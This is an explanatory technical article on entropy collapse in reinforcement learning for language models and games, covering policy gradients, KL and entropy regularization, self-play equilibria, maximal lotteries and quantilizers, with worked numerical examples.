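# Trained randomness and entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

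## What is a stochastic policy, and what does it mean for its entropy to collapse?

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The system's choices are usually quite random at the start of training. They then tend to become less random, sometimes until the system makes the same choice every time. This extreme case is usually called "entropy collapse". People who train language models mostly treat it as a hindrance to learning. It is a different problem for someone who wants the finished system to make random choices, such as giving each of two equally good answers half the time.

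### Policies and how training changes them

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. It assigns each situation a probability distribution over the available actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. This policy is deterministic because one action always has probability 1. A stochastic policy spreads the probability across multiple actions, for instance by turning the heater on eight times out of ten at 69°F.

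A language model is a stochastic policy over text. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard formal description, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set out, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a number, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

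p(j) = exp(z(j)/T) / Σ exp(z(i)/T)

Whoever runs the model can choose the temperature T, which *ARES* (2025) describes as controlling how sharp the distribution is. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% when T is 1, those become about 80% and 20% when T is 0.6. As T approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 100%. But at any positive temperature, softmax gives every token some probability, so a softmax policy never becomes perfectly deterministic.

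The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Often the exact text matters less than the outcome, such as the final answer to an arithmetic problem or the molecule that a string of symbols describes. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that lead to it.

Policy-gradient methods train such a policy directly. They sample some actions, see how each one scored, and nudge the network's parameters θ along the gradient

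∇J(θ) = E[ A · ∇ log π(action | situation) ]

where J is the expected reward, π is the policy and A is the advantage: how much better the action did than the policy's average in that situation. A positive advantage pushes the action's probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from DeepSeek, estimates the advantage by comparing several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The two right answers get the same advantage however different they are. If all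 eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no update.

Rewards for language models come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its score is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests and exact-match checks as typical examples.

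A learned reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its score too hard can end up with high scores and bad answers. RLHF therefore usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model training started from. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

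KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) )

Training then maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, and the best policy for that objective is the reference model reweighted towards high reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If the reference model splits its choices 50/50, a policy at 90/10 has a divergence of about 0.53 bits from it, and a policy that always picks the same option has a divergence of exactly 1 bit, so the penalty is finite even for total collapse. Many recipes for training reasoning models no longer include this penalty. Lambert lists Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the models whose developers removed it, as training runs grew longer and checkable rewards proved less prone to over-optimization.

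### Entropy, and its collapse

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For options with probabilities p(1), p(2) and so on,

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a 90/10 choice has 0.47, a 99/1 choice has 0.08 and a certainty has none. Among n equally likely options the entropy is log₂ n. (Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms instead, which gives a fair coin 0.69 "nats".)

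The formula gives the token entropy when applied to a language model's next-token distribution. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) stresses that this number describes the distribution at a position in the text and doesn't depend on which token the model then draws. The same word can be almost certain in one sentence and only one of several likely options in another. Researchers usually average token entropies to get a single figure for a whole model. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines "policy entropy" as the mean token entropy over the positions in a response, averaged again over responses and prompts. Most curves of entropy during RLVR training show this average.

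*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a substantial fall in the model's entropy during training that ends at a markedly low level, with the probability concentrated on a few tokens. Mode collapse is a related but different term, meaning that the policy concentrates on one or a few outcomes even though others are just as good.

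### Two uses of randomness

Nearly all of the worry about entropy collapse is about exploration. If a policy never tries unusual actions, training cannot reinforce the ones that work better, and GRPO in particular learns nothing from a group of identical answers. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes collapse as a policy becoming too deterministic too early and getting stuck in narrow ways of reasoning. It also names an opposite failure, "entropy explosion", in which so much randomness remains that noise swamps the learning signal. On this view, the right amount of entropy is whatever makes learning go best, and the policy no longer needs any once training has found the best answer.

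In other cases the designer wants the randomness, and the goal of training is a mixed policy, which gives substantial probability to two or more outcomes in the same situation. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, define one for problems with several correct solutions, in which wrong solutions get probability zero and all correct ones get equal shares. They prove that this policy is the best protection against losing some of the solutions later. If a problem has four correct solutions and a change in conditions rules one of them out, the uniform policy is still right three times out of four, while a policy that had settled on the excluded solution is never right. Both policies earned the same ordinary RLVR reward before the change.

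Exploration noise and a deliberate mixture can be hard to tell apart during training, because both come from the same softmax and raise the same entropy curve. Exploration only requires the policy to keep trying things for long enough, but a deliberate mixture requires something that holds an outcome's probability at, say, 30%. A method that merely slows collapse may not do that. So a paper that reports a cure for entropy collapse often hasn't shown that its method can maintain a deliberate mixture.

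### Why token entropy and outcome entropy can part ways

Outcome entropy is the entropy of the distribution over outcomes, and it is the quantity that matters for a mixed policy. For responses of a fixed length, two identities tie it to the usual average:

entropy of the response = outcome entropy + wording entropy

average token entropy = entropy of the response / number of tokens

Wording entropy here means the uncertainty about the text that remains once the outcome is known.

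Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token response in which 999 tokens are certain and one is a fair coin flip that decides the answer. Its outcome entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, but its average token entropy is 0.001 bit, so the model would look fully collapsed on a plot of policy entropy. A second model always reaches the same answer but words it in a hundred equally likely ways, again over 1,000 tokens. Its outcome entropy is zero, but its average token entropy is about 0.0066 bit, nearly seven times the first model's.

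The entropy of the outcome cannot exceed the entropy of the whole response, which is the average entropy per token times the number of tokens. A long response can therefore allow varied outcomes even when the average is low. At an average of 0.003 bits per token, a 1,000-token response has 3 bits in total, enough for an even choice among eight outcomes.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, separated the tokens of mathematical reasoning into routine execution, such as arithmetic, and planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach". Routine tokens far outnumber planning tokens, so the average token entropy falls as the model becomes sure of its arithmetic. Over the same training, the entropy of the mix of planning phrases rose steadily in Qwen models and, after a turning point, in a Llama model. This is good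 evidence that the token average can mislead, but weaker evidence about how varied the final answers are, because a model can try more plans and still arrive at one answer.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found the opposite pattern in Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. They sampled 16 stories per writing prompt from the base model and from a version trained to reason. An index of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Neither measure is an entropy, and reinforcement learning was only the last of three training stages, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. It does show that a model's outputs can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning.

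Measuring outcome entropy takes more work than reading off token probabilities, because it requires sampling many responses to the same prompt, sorting them by outcome and computing the entropy of the frequencies. This is manageable for maths problems because they have only a limited set of distinct final answers, as Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) point out in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. Sorting stories takes judgement. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a language model to label each story by main character, location, genre and five other features, then averages the entropy of the labels over the eight features. Small samples limit what these estimates can detect. An estimate from sixteen responses cannot exceed 4 bits, and an outcome with a true probability of 1% will be missing from about 85% of such samples.

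Many papers report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It draws n answers, counts the c correct ones and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten answers of which two are correct, pass@5 comes to 0.78. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67, and the shortcut is too low on average. The estimator assumes, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes, that the n answers are independent draws from the model and that n is reasonably large relative to k.

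Pass@k detects some kinds of collapse. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves the same half of the problems both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 10 the first scores 0.999 and the second still scores 0.5. Lochab and colleagues therefore treat a rise in pass@1 together with a fall in pass@k as a sign of lost diversity in RLVR. But pass@k doesn't detect collapse among correct answers, because a model that gives the same correct solution to a problem every time scores 1 for every k.

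### What it would mean for a mixture to survive

Suppose developers deliberately train a policy to pick outcome A with probability 0.7 and outcome B with probability 0.3. They then optimize it further, build a larger version, or fine-tune it on another task. No published experiment appears to test from start to finish whether the policy would still choose at random, so an answer has to combine theory with the most similar experiments.

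"Survive" could mean that the probabilities stay at 70/30 or within a few points of it. This is the demanding sense, and measuring entropy isn't enough to confirm it, because a policy that has swapped to 30/70 has the same entropy, 0.88 bits. That requires comparing the probabilities themselves or measuring their divergence from the intended mixture.

In a looser sense, a policy can remain a mixture even if its probabilities drift. A policy that moves from 70/30 to 85/15 has changed its behaviour considerably, but it still produces both outcomes noticeably often. That may be adequate for a writer who wants varied suggestions, but it would not be for a lottery.

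The policy may also end up with one outcome for practical purposes. Softmax probabilities never reach zero, so the cutoff is partly a convention and depends on how people use the model. If the policy gives A a probability of 99.9% and B 0.1%, a user who asks ten times will almost certainly see only A, while a service that answers a million requests a day will still produce B about a thousand times.

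## When is choosing at random the best policy?

In most problems where people use reinforcement learning, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one. This follows from a short calculation. A random policy can do better than every deterministic one only when an assumption behind that calculation fails.

### Expected reward is a weighted average

Suppose a policy produces outcome y with probability p(y), and that outcome earns reward r(y). The expected reward is

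J = Σ p(y) r(y)

which is linear in the probabilities. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so no mixture beats the best single outcome. If outcome A earns 1 and outcome B earns 0.9, a 70/30 policy earns 0.97. Each percentage point of probability that moves from B to A adds 0.001, and it adds the same amount at 99/1 as at 70/30. The best policy always picks A.

If A and B both earn 1, the expected reward J is 1 for every split between them, so policies at 50/50, 70/30 and 100/0 are all optimal. If noise in training pushes the policy from 70/30 to 80/20, the reward doesn't push it back. Rewards that only mark answers right or wrong create the same kind of tie among all the correct answers to a problem.

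The argument carries over to long sequences of choices. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) starts from the standard theorem that at least one deterministic policy is optimal if a problem has finitely many states and actions and the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and that the rewards don't depend on how often the policy picks each action. Each case below drops one of these assumptions.

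### Opponents who respond

In rock-paper-scissors, the value of playing rock depends on how often the other player expects it. Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper gains r − s per round on average, one who always plays scissors gains p − r, and one who always plays rock gains s − p. These gains sum to zero, so at least one of these opponents comes out ahead on average unless all three gains are zero, which happens only when each probability is one third. An opponent who always plays paper gains 0.25 per round on average against a 50/25/25 policy and wins every round against a policy that always plays rock.

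If both players use the one-third policy, neither can gain by changing alone, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. Randomizing helps only because the opponent can respond. Against someone who plays each option a third of the time and never adapts, every policy averages zero, including always playing rock.

Training a policy against copies of itself (self-play) doesn't reliably find such an equilibrium. If both copies play rock too often, paper earns more, so both shift to paper, which makes scissors the better choice, and so on. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) studies learning rules that favour the actions that have earned the most reward so far. It proves that in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability, the policies keep returning close to where they started and never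 settle. Their average over time does approach the equilibrium, but averaging neural networks is difficult.

Their remedy makes the reward depend on the policy itself. Each player's reward for action a loses the term

η log( π(a) / μ(a) )

and gains the same term computed for the opponent. Here μ is a reference policy and η sets the strength. A player that uses an action more often than the reference does now earns less from it. This stops the cycling but moves the equilibrium, so the method solves the altered game, takes the solution as the next reference and repeats. The sequence of solutions converges to the equilibrium of the original game.

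DeepNash, a DeepMind system for the board game Stratego, does this with a neural network. Stratego players can't see which pieces their opponent has placed where, so a predictable player is easy to beat. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a small game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Training starts from a reference policy that plays heads 99.9% of the time. By the end of the first round, one player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%, and later rounds bring the pair closer to equilibrium. In Stratego, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players.

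*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later system, Ataraxos, beat the most decorated human Stratego player with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Ataraxos also trains with a pull towards randomness, which starts strong and gradually weakens. When the researchers weakened it too quickly, the policy improved fast, but then its entropy collapsed, after which it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit. Entropy can therefore collapse even in a game where good play requires randomness. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment on a card game with hidden hands. The policy steadily lost entropy when its training included no reward for entropy, and a moderate entropy reward gave the best play of the strengths tested.

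Ordinary policy-gradient training can work well in such games if it includes enough regularization. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared algorithms over 7,000 training runs on five games, all small enough that they could compute exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against each trained policy. The algorithms that game theorists designed for hidden information did no better than well-tuned general ones. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have underrated the general methods partly because these games usually need more entropy regularization than single-agent problems.

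### Situations that look alike

An agent may also gain from randomness when it can't tell which situation it is in. Singh and colleagues give an example equivalent to a robot moving between two rooms that look identical. The exit is on the left in the first room and on the right in the second. Taking the exit gives a reward of 1 and leads to the other room. Going the wrong way gives a reward of −1 and leaves the robot where it was. The robot has no memory, so it has to use the same probabilities of going left and right in both rooms.

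A robot that always goes left gets out of the first room at most once. It then walks into the wall of the second room forever, losing 1 each time. A robot that flips a coin averages zero. More generally, a robot that goes left with probability p ends up spending a share p of its time in the second room, and its long-run average reward per step is

(1 − p)(2p − 1) + p(1 − 2p) = −(2p − 1)²

This is zero at 50/50, −0.16 at 70/30 and −1 for a robot that never varies. The curve has a single peak, at an even split, whereas the line between two tied outcomes is flat. It bends because the robot's choices affect which room it is in, and therefore the value of going left.

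With one bit of memory, the robot no longer needs randomness. It can alternate between left and right, which leads to at most one mistake and then earns a reward of 1 on every step. Randomness here makes up for missing information, so a designer who supplies that information can expect further training to remove the randomness.

### Protection against change

A mixture can also protect a policy against changes that training didn't include. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds the policy's entropy, times a coefficient, to the expected reward. They imagine an adversary who looks at the policy and then replaces the rewards r with worse ones r̃, within a budget ε:

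log Σ exp( r(a) − r̃(a) ) ≤ ε

For a single choice among a few options, with a coefficient of 1 and natural logarithms, their result comes down to

worst-case reward = expected reward + entropy − ε

One of the paper's examples has two options with rewards of 2 and 1. Always taking the better option guarantees a reward of only 1.00, because the adversary can use its whole budget of 1 to lower that option's reward. An even split guarantees 1.19. Taking the better option about 73% of the time gives the best guarantee, 1.31, and also maximizes reward plus entropy.

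In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around it. In another experiment, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimizer searched for the worst direction to move the hole. Both policies coped with small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm.

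For changes in how the environment behaves, rather than in the reward, the guarantee covers only policies trained on a more pessimistic version of the reward, which can be hard to compute. The protection was also substantial only with large entropy coefficients.

The mixture improves the worst case, but not necessarily the average. In the earlier example of four correct solutions, one of which stops working, the even mixture succeeds 75% of the time whichever one fails. If each solution is equally likely to fail, a policy that always gives the same answer also averages 75%, but it is either always right or always wrong. Expected reward therefore remains linear in the mixture's probabilities when training samples possible changes at random and scores the policy by its average. The mixture has an advantage only if the objective includes the worst case, or an entropy term as a proxy for it.

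### Groups whose preferences form a cycle

Ana, Bob and Carla are choosing a colour. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob's order is green, red, blue, and Carla's is blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Whichever colour a system picks, a majority would prefer another one.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use this example to argue that a language model trained on people's preferences should sometimes answer at random. They propose a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. For each pair of options, let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

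Σ p(a) M(a, b) q(b) ≥ 0

If one option is drawn from p and another from q, the average majority margin favours p or is zero. This makes p an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each name an option and the loser pays the winner the margin. With the three colours, that game is rock-paper-scissors, and the only maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models. It trains a network to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then looks for a policy whose answers would beat any other policy's at least half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method and its variants approximate maximal lotteries.

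Munos and colleagues compare the Nash policy with ordinary RLHF on a population of three types. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the remaining pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, answer 1 gets a slightly higher score from a reward model than the other two, so a policy that maximizes the score always gives answer 1. The Nash policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. If the first type grew until it was slightly more common than the others, the score-maximizing policy would switch to always giving answer 2, while the Nash policy's probabilities would shift by a few percentage points.

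As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, a maximal lottery gives all the probability to an option that beats every other by majority, even when people disagree. A population split 51 to 49 between two answers therefore gets the majority's answer every time, not 51% of the time. At exactly 50 to 50, the margin is zero, and every mixture of the two answers is a maximal lottery.

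Adding a KL penalty settles such ties. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalty leaves the preference game with a single equilibrium. But when two answers are exactly tied, that equilibrium is the reference model's own split between them, and the people whose preferences went into the training have no influence on that split.

### Mixtures wanted for other reasons

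Designers can also want randomness that their reward does not encourage, often for the sake of variety. Someone who asks a language model for a story idea ten times probably wants ten different ideas. But if training scores each answer separately, ten copies of the best idea earn at least as much as ten different ones.

Fairness between tied options is another reason to choose at random. If two applicants are equally qualified for one place, a coin flip treats them alike, whereas choosing by alphabetical order favours one of them. The expected quality of the choice is the same either way. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make this point about RLHF using the three colours, which should all get the same score. Chance in training would leave one slightly ahead, and the policy would then favour it for no good reason.

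Randomness can also limit how hard a system optimizes. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, with probabilities proportional to those in the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

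The safety argument rests on an inequality that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states formally. If D(a) is the base probability of an action and Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Suppose actions can also do hidden damage c(a), never negative, that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer picks each action with at most 1/q times its base probability. Multiplying both sides of this bound by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected damage is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For example, suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the plan that looks best would do 1,000 units of damage while the others would do none. The person's expected damage is 1 unit. A maximizer always picks the harmful plan and does 1,000 units. A quantilizer with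 q = 0.1 picks it 1% of the time, for an expected damage of 10 units.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee against hidden costs gets more utility. But the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and repeated choices weaken it. Two draws with q = 0.1 can make a pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. Carey adds that the guarantee fails if the part of the goal missing from the utility function has no upper limit. In his tests on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

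A quantilizer's random mixture is harder to preserve during training than a random choice between tied actions. The actions in its top 10% usually differ in utility, so further training on that utility favours the best of them and tends to make the choice less random. If the designers gave every action in the top 10% the same reward, training would no longer favour the best ones, but nothing would keep the actions in their original proportions.

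### Paid-for and tolerated mixtures

With some objectives, moving the probabilities away from a particular mixture lowers the value. The forgetful robot's expected reward, for example, falls as its policy moves away from a 50/50 split. With other objectives, moving probability between the outcomes leaves the value unchanged. If each of two answers earns a reward of 1, every split between them has the same expected reward.

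Calculating the objective at the intended mixture and at a few shifted ones is usually enough to tell whether the intended mixture is better than the alternatives or only as good. The calculation has to include whatever makes mixing worthwhile. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture is the best policy against an opponent who adapts, but every policy scores the same on average against a fixed opponent who mixes evenly. A mixture can therefore lose its advantage during a project without any change to the policy, for example if developers stop updating the opponent.

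When a policy is already near the target mixture, moving closer can add very little reward. The robot loses 0.16 per step at 70/30 but only 0.01 at 55/45 and 0.0004 at 51/49, and a training signal that small is easily lost in noise. Even when the reward favors a mixture, an algorithm may not find it, as the cycling in self-play shows.

Suppose a language model has been trained to give two equally good answers 70% and 30% of the time. If later training rewards both answers equally, that split earns no more than any other. To make the reward maintain the split, developers have to change it so that an answer earns less when the model overuses it. Researchers took a similar approach when they trained agents to choose at random between short and long runs.

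## What do entropy bonuses and KL penalties guarantee?

Entropy bonuses, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and KL penalties are two standard ways to lower the reward for an answer as the policy uses it more. With either one, when two outcomes have equal reward, the different ways to split probability between them are no longer all equally good. Exactly one policy is best, and it gives some probability to everything the reference model might produce. But that policy can still be nearly deterministic, and training doesn't always reach it.

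### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Part of the idea comes from research on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues modelled how drivers choose routes. Drivers don't always take the best route, so the model made a route's probability grow exponentially with its reward, which left worse routes unlikely but possible.

Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains how to train a policy on the same principle. The usual policy gradient needs only one change, which is to subtract the log-probability of each action from its reward. With a coefficient α, this gives

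adjusted reward = r(a) − α log π(a)

If α is 0.1, an action that the policy takes 70% of the time gains a bonus of 0.036, and one that it takes 30% of the time gains 0.120. When the two rewards are equal before the bonus, the rarer action earns more in total, so training moves the policy back towards an even split.

Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues built the robot-learning method soft actor-critic on this objective in 2018. Their convergence proof, which *DIME* (2025) restates, covers a procedure that alternates between two steps. One step estimates how much reward and entropy the current policy will collect after each action, and the other shifts the policy towards the actions with higher estimates. No round makes the policy worse, and under certain assumptions the policy converges to the best one for reward plus entropy. The proof doesn't show how random that best policy is, because that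 depends on the rewards and the coefficient.

### The best policy for the regularized objective

For a choice among outcomes y, the objective with a KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ref(y) )

where ref is the reference model. Collecting everything under one sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ log π(y) − log( ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The quantities ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

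G(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting G into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖G)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the target distribution, G. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the identity to show that if the policy can't match G exactly, the best available policy is the one with the smallest KL(π‖G).

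An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. With N options, the divergence from the uniform distribution is log N − H(π), so subtracting β times the divergence equals adding β times the entropy, apart from a constant. The target is then proportional to exp(r(y)/β), with no reference term. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1 and a coefficient of 1, the better option gets a probability of about 73%. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) calls this target the "exponentiated payoff distribution", and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives it for language models.

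A uniform reference suits a robot with a handful of actions better than it suits a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make sense and earn a reward of 1, while the rest are gibberish and earn 0. Most of the target's probability is on sensible text only if exp(1/α) is larger than 10³⁷⁰, which requires α below about 0.0012. But at that value, two sensible texts whose rewards differ by 0.1 differ in probability by a factor of 10³⁷. So a bonus strong enough to give sensible texts of slightly different quality similar probabilities would also put most of the target's probability on gibberish.

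The bonus also measures entropy over texts rather than outcomes, so if two answers earn the same reward but one has 100 times as many possible wordings, the target distribution gives that answer 100 times the probability.

Some training recipes use both terms. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work out the target for a KL penalty with coefficient β and an entropy bonus with coefficient η:

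G(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( r(y)/(β+η) )

The entropy bonus makes the target distribution less sensitive to differences in probability under the reference. Suppose two outcomes have equal reward, and one is 9 times as likely as the other under the reference. If the entropy and KL coefficients are equal, that outcome is only 3 times as likely under the target, because the ratio becomes its square root.

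### How the target splits two outcomes

Z cancels when we compare two outcomes, which leaves a simple formula for their odds under a KL penalty:

G(a)/G(b) = ref(a)/ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

The table shows the odds that this formula gives for outcomes A and B in three cases. The reference gives A and B equal probability in one case and makes A nine times as likely as B in the other two.

| β | Even reference, A earns 0.1 more | Reference 9 to 1 for A, equal rewards | Reference 9 to 1 for A, B earns 0.1 more |
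|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 for A | 9 to 1 for A | 8.1 to 1 for A |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 for A | 9 to 1 for A | 3.3 to 1 for A |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 for A | 9 to 1 for A | 2,400 to 1 for B |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 for A | 9 to 1 for A | 3 × 10⁴² to 1 for B |

A KL penalty best protects a deliberate mixture when the outcomes earn equal rewards. If the reference model splits its choices 70/30 between two such outcomes, the optimal policy is also 70/30 for every penalty weight β above zero. But the penalty protects whatever split the reference model has. If developers use a copy from before they trained the mixture, the penalty favours the older split.

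When rewards are unequal, the odds depend heavily on β. If the reference policy is split 50/50 and developers want a 70/30 split, they need a reward gap of 0.85β, or 0.0085 when β is 0.01. If the gap is too large by just 0.01, the target becomes 86/14. At β = 0.001, the same error makes it 99.998/0.002. An error the size of β multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Equal average rewards don't guarantee an even split between two answers either. Suppose every text that leads to answer A scores 0.50, while half of the texts that lead to B score 0.45 and half score 0.55. If the reference model is equally likely to give A or B, and β = 0.01, the target favours B by 74 to 1, because the exponential gives B's higher-scoring texts far more weight. This problem doesn't arise when a program checks only the final answer, but it does when a reward model's scores also depend on style.

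### Targets that are already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues use the odds formula to argue that much of the collapse in reinforcement learning comes from the objective itself. Even perfect optimization would produce a narrow distribution. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, and at that value the target gives almost no probability to any outcome that scores 0.1 below the best. Correct answers with equal scores have the same relative probabilities in the target as in the reference model, so lowering β doesn't make the rarer ones more likely relative to the others.

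The formula was tested on a small simulated policy that chose among 100 options. Two groups of options had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model strongly favoured the 0.75 group. The formula predicts that the policy will switch its preference to the 1.0 group when β falls below about 0.132. In the simulation, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With a small β, the policy settled on the highest-reward options. With a large β, it covered more of the good options but also chose bad ones more often.

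*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as only counteracting a collapse caused by maximizing expected reward. That is fair when rewards differ. But when several outcomes have the same reward, every way of dividing probability among them gives the same expected reward, so the policy that maximizes the penalized objective favors a few of them only if the reference policy does.

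The 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, states in its abstract that in common settings the objective by construction causes diversity to collapse, whatever algorithm optimizes it. This is convincing for those settings, since base models rarely give different answers equal probability and learned reward models rarely give them exactly equal rewards. It does not hold in general, because when the rewards are exactly tied and the reference distribution is even, the target distribution is also even.

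### Why nonzero probability is not variety

Some papers argue that regularization does prevent collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them. It claims that KL or entropy regularization prevents mode collapse in this contest because every action keeps a nonzero probability. The premise is true of the target distribution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then Z is at most exp(1/β), so

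G(y) ≥ ref(y) · exp(−1/β)

At β = 1, every outcome keeps at least 37% of its reference probability. This floor drops to 0.0045% at β = 0.1 and to about 4 × 10⁻⁴²% at β = 0.01. A floor that low rules out little except a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax policy never reaches anyway.

At the table's odds of 22,000 to 1, the less likely outcome has a probability of 0.0045%, so a thousand samples have only about a 4% chance of including it. The entropy is 0.0007 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. This policy satisfies the claim, though most people would call it collapsed.

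In the same paper's experiments, removing the entropy term lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9%. Regularization seems to have improved training, but accuracy doesn't measure how varied the model's output was.

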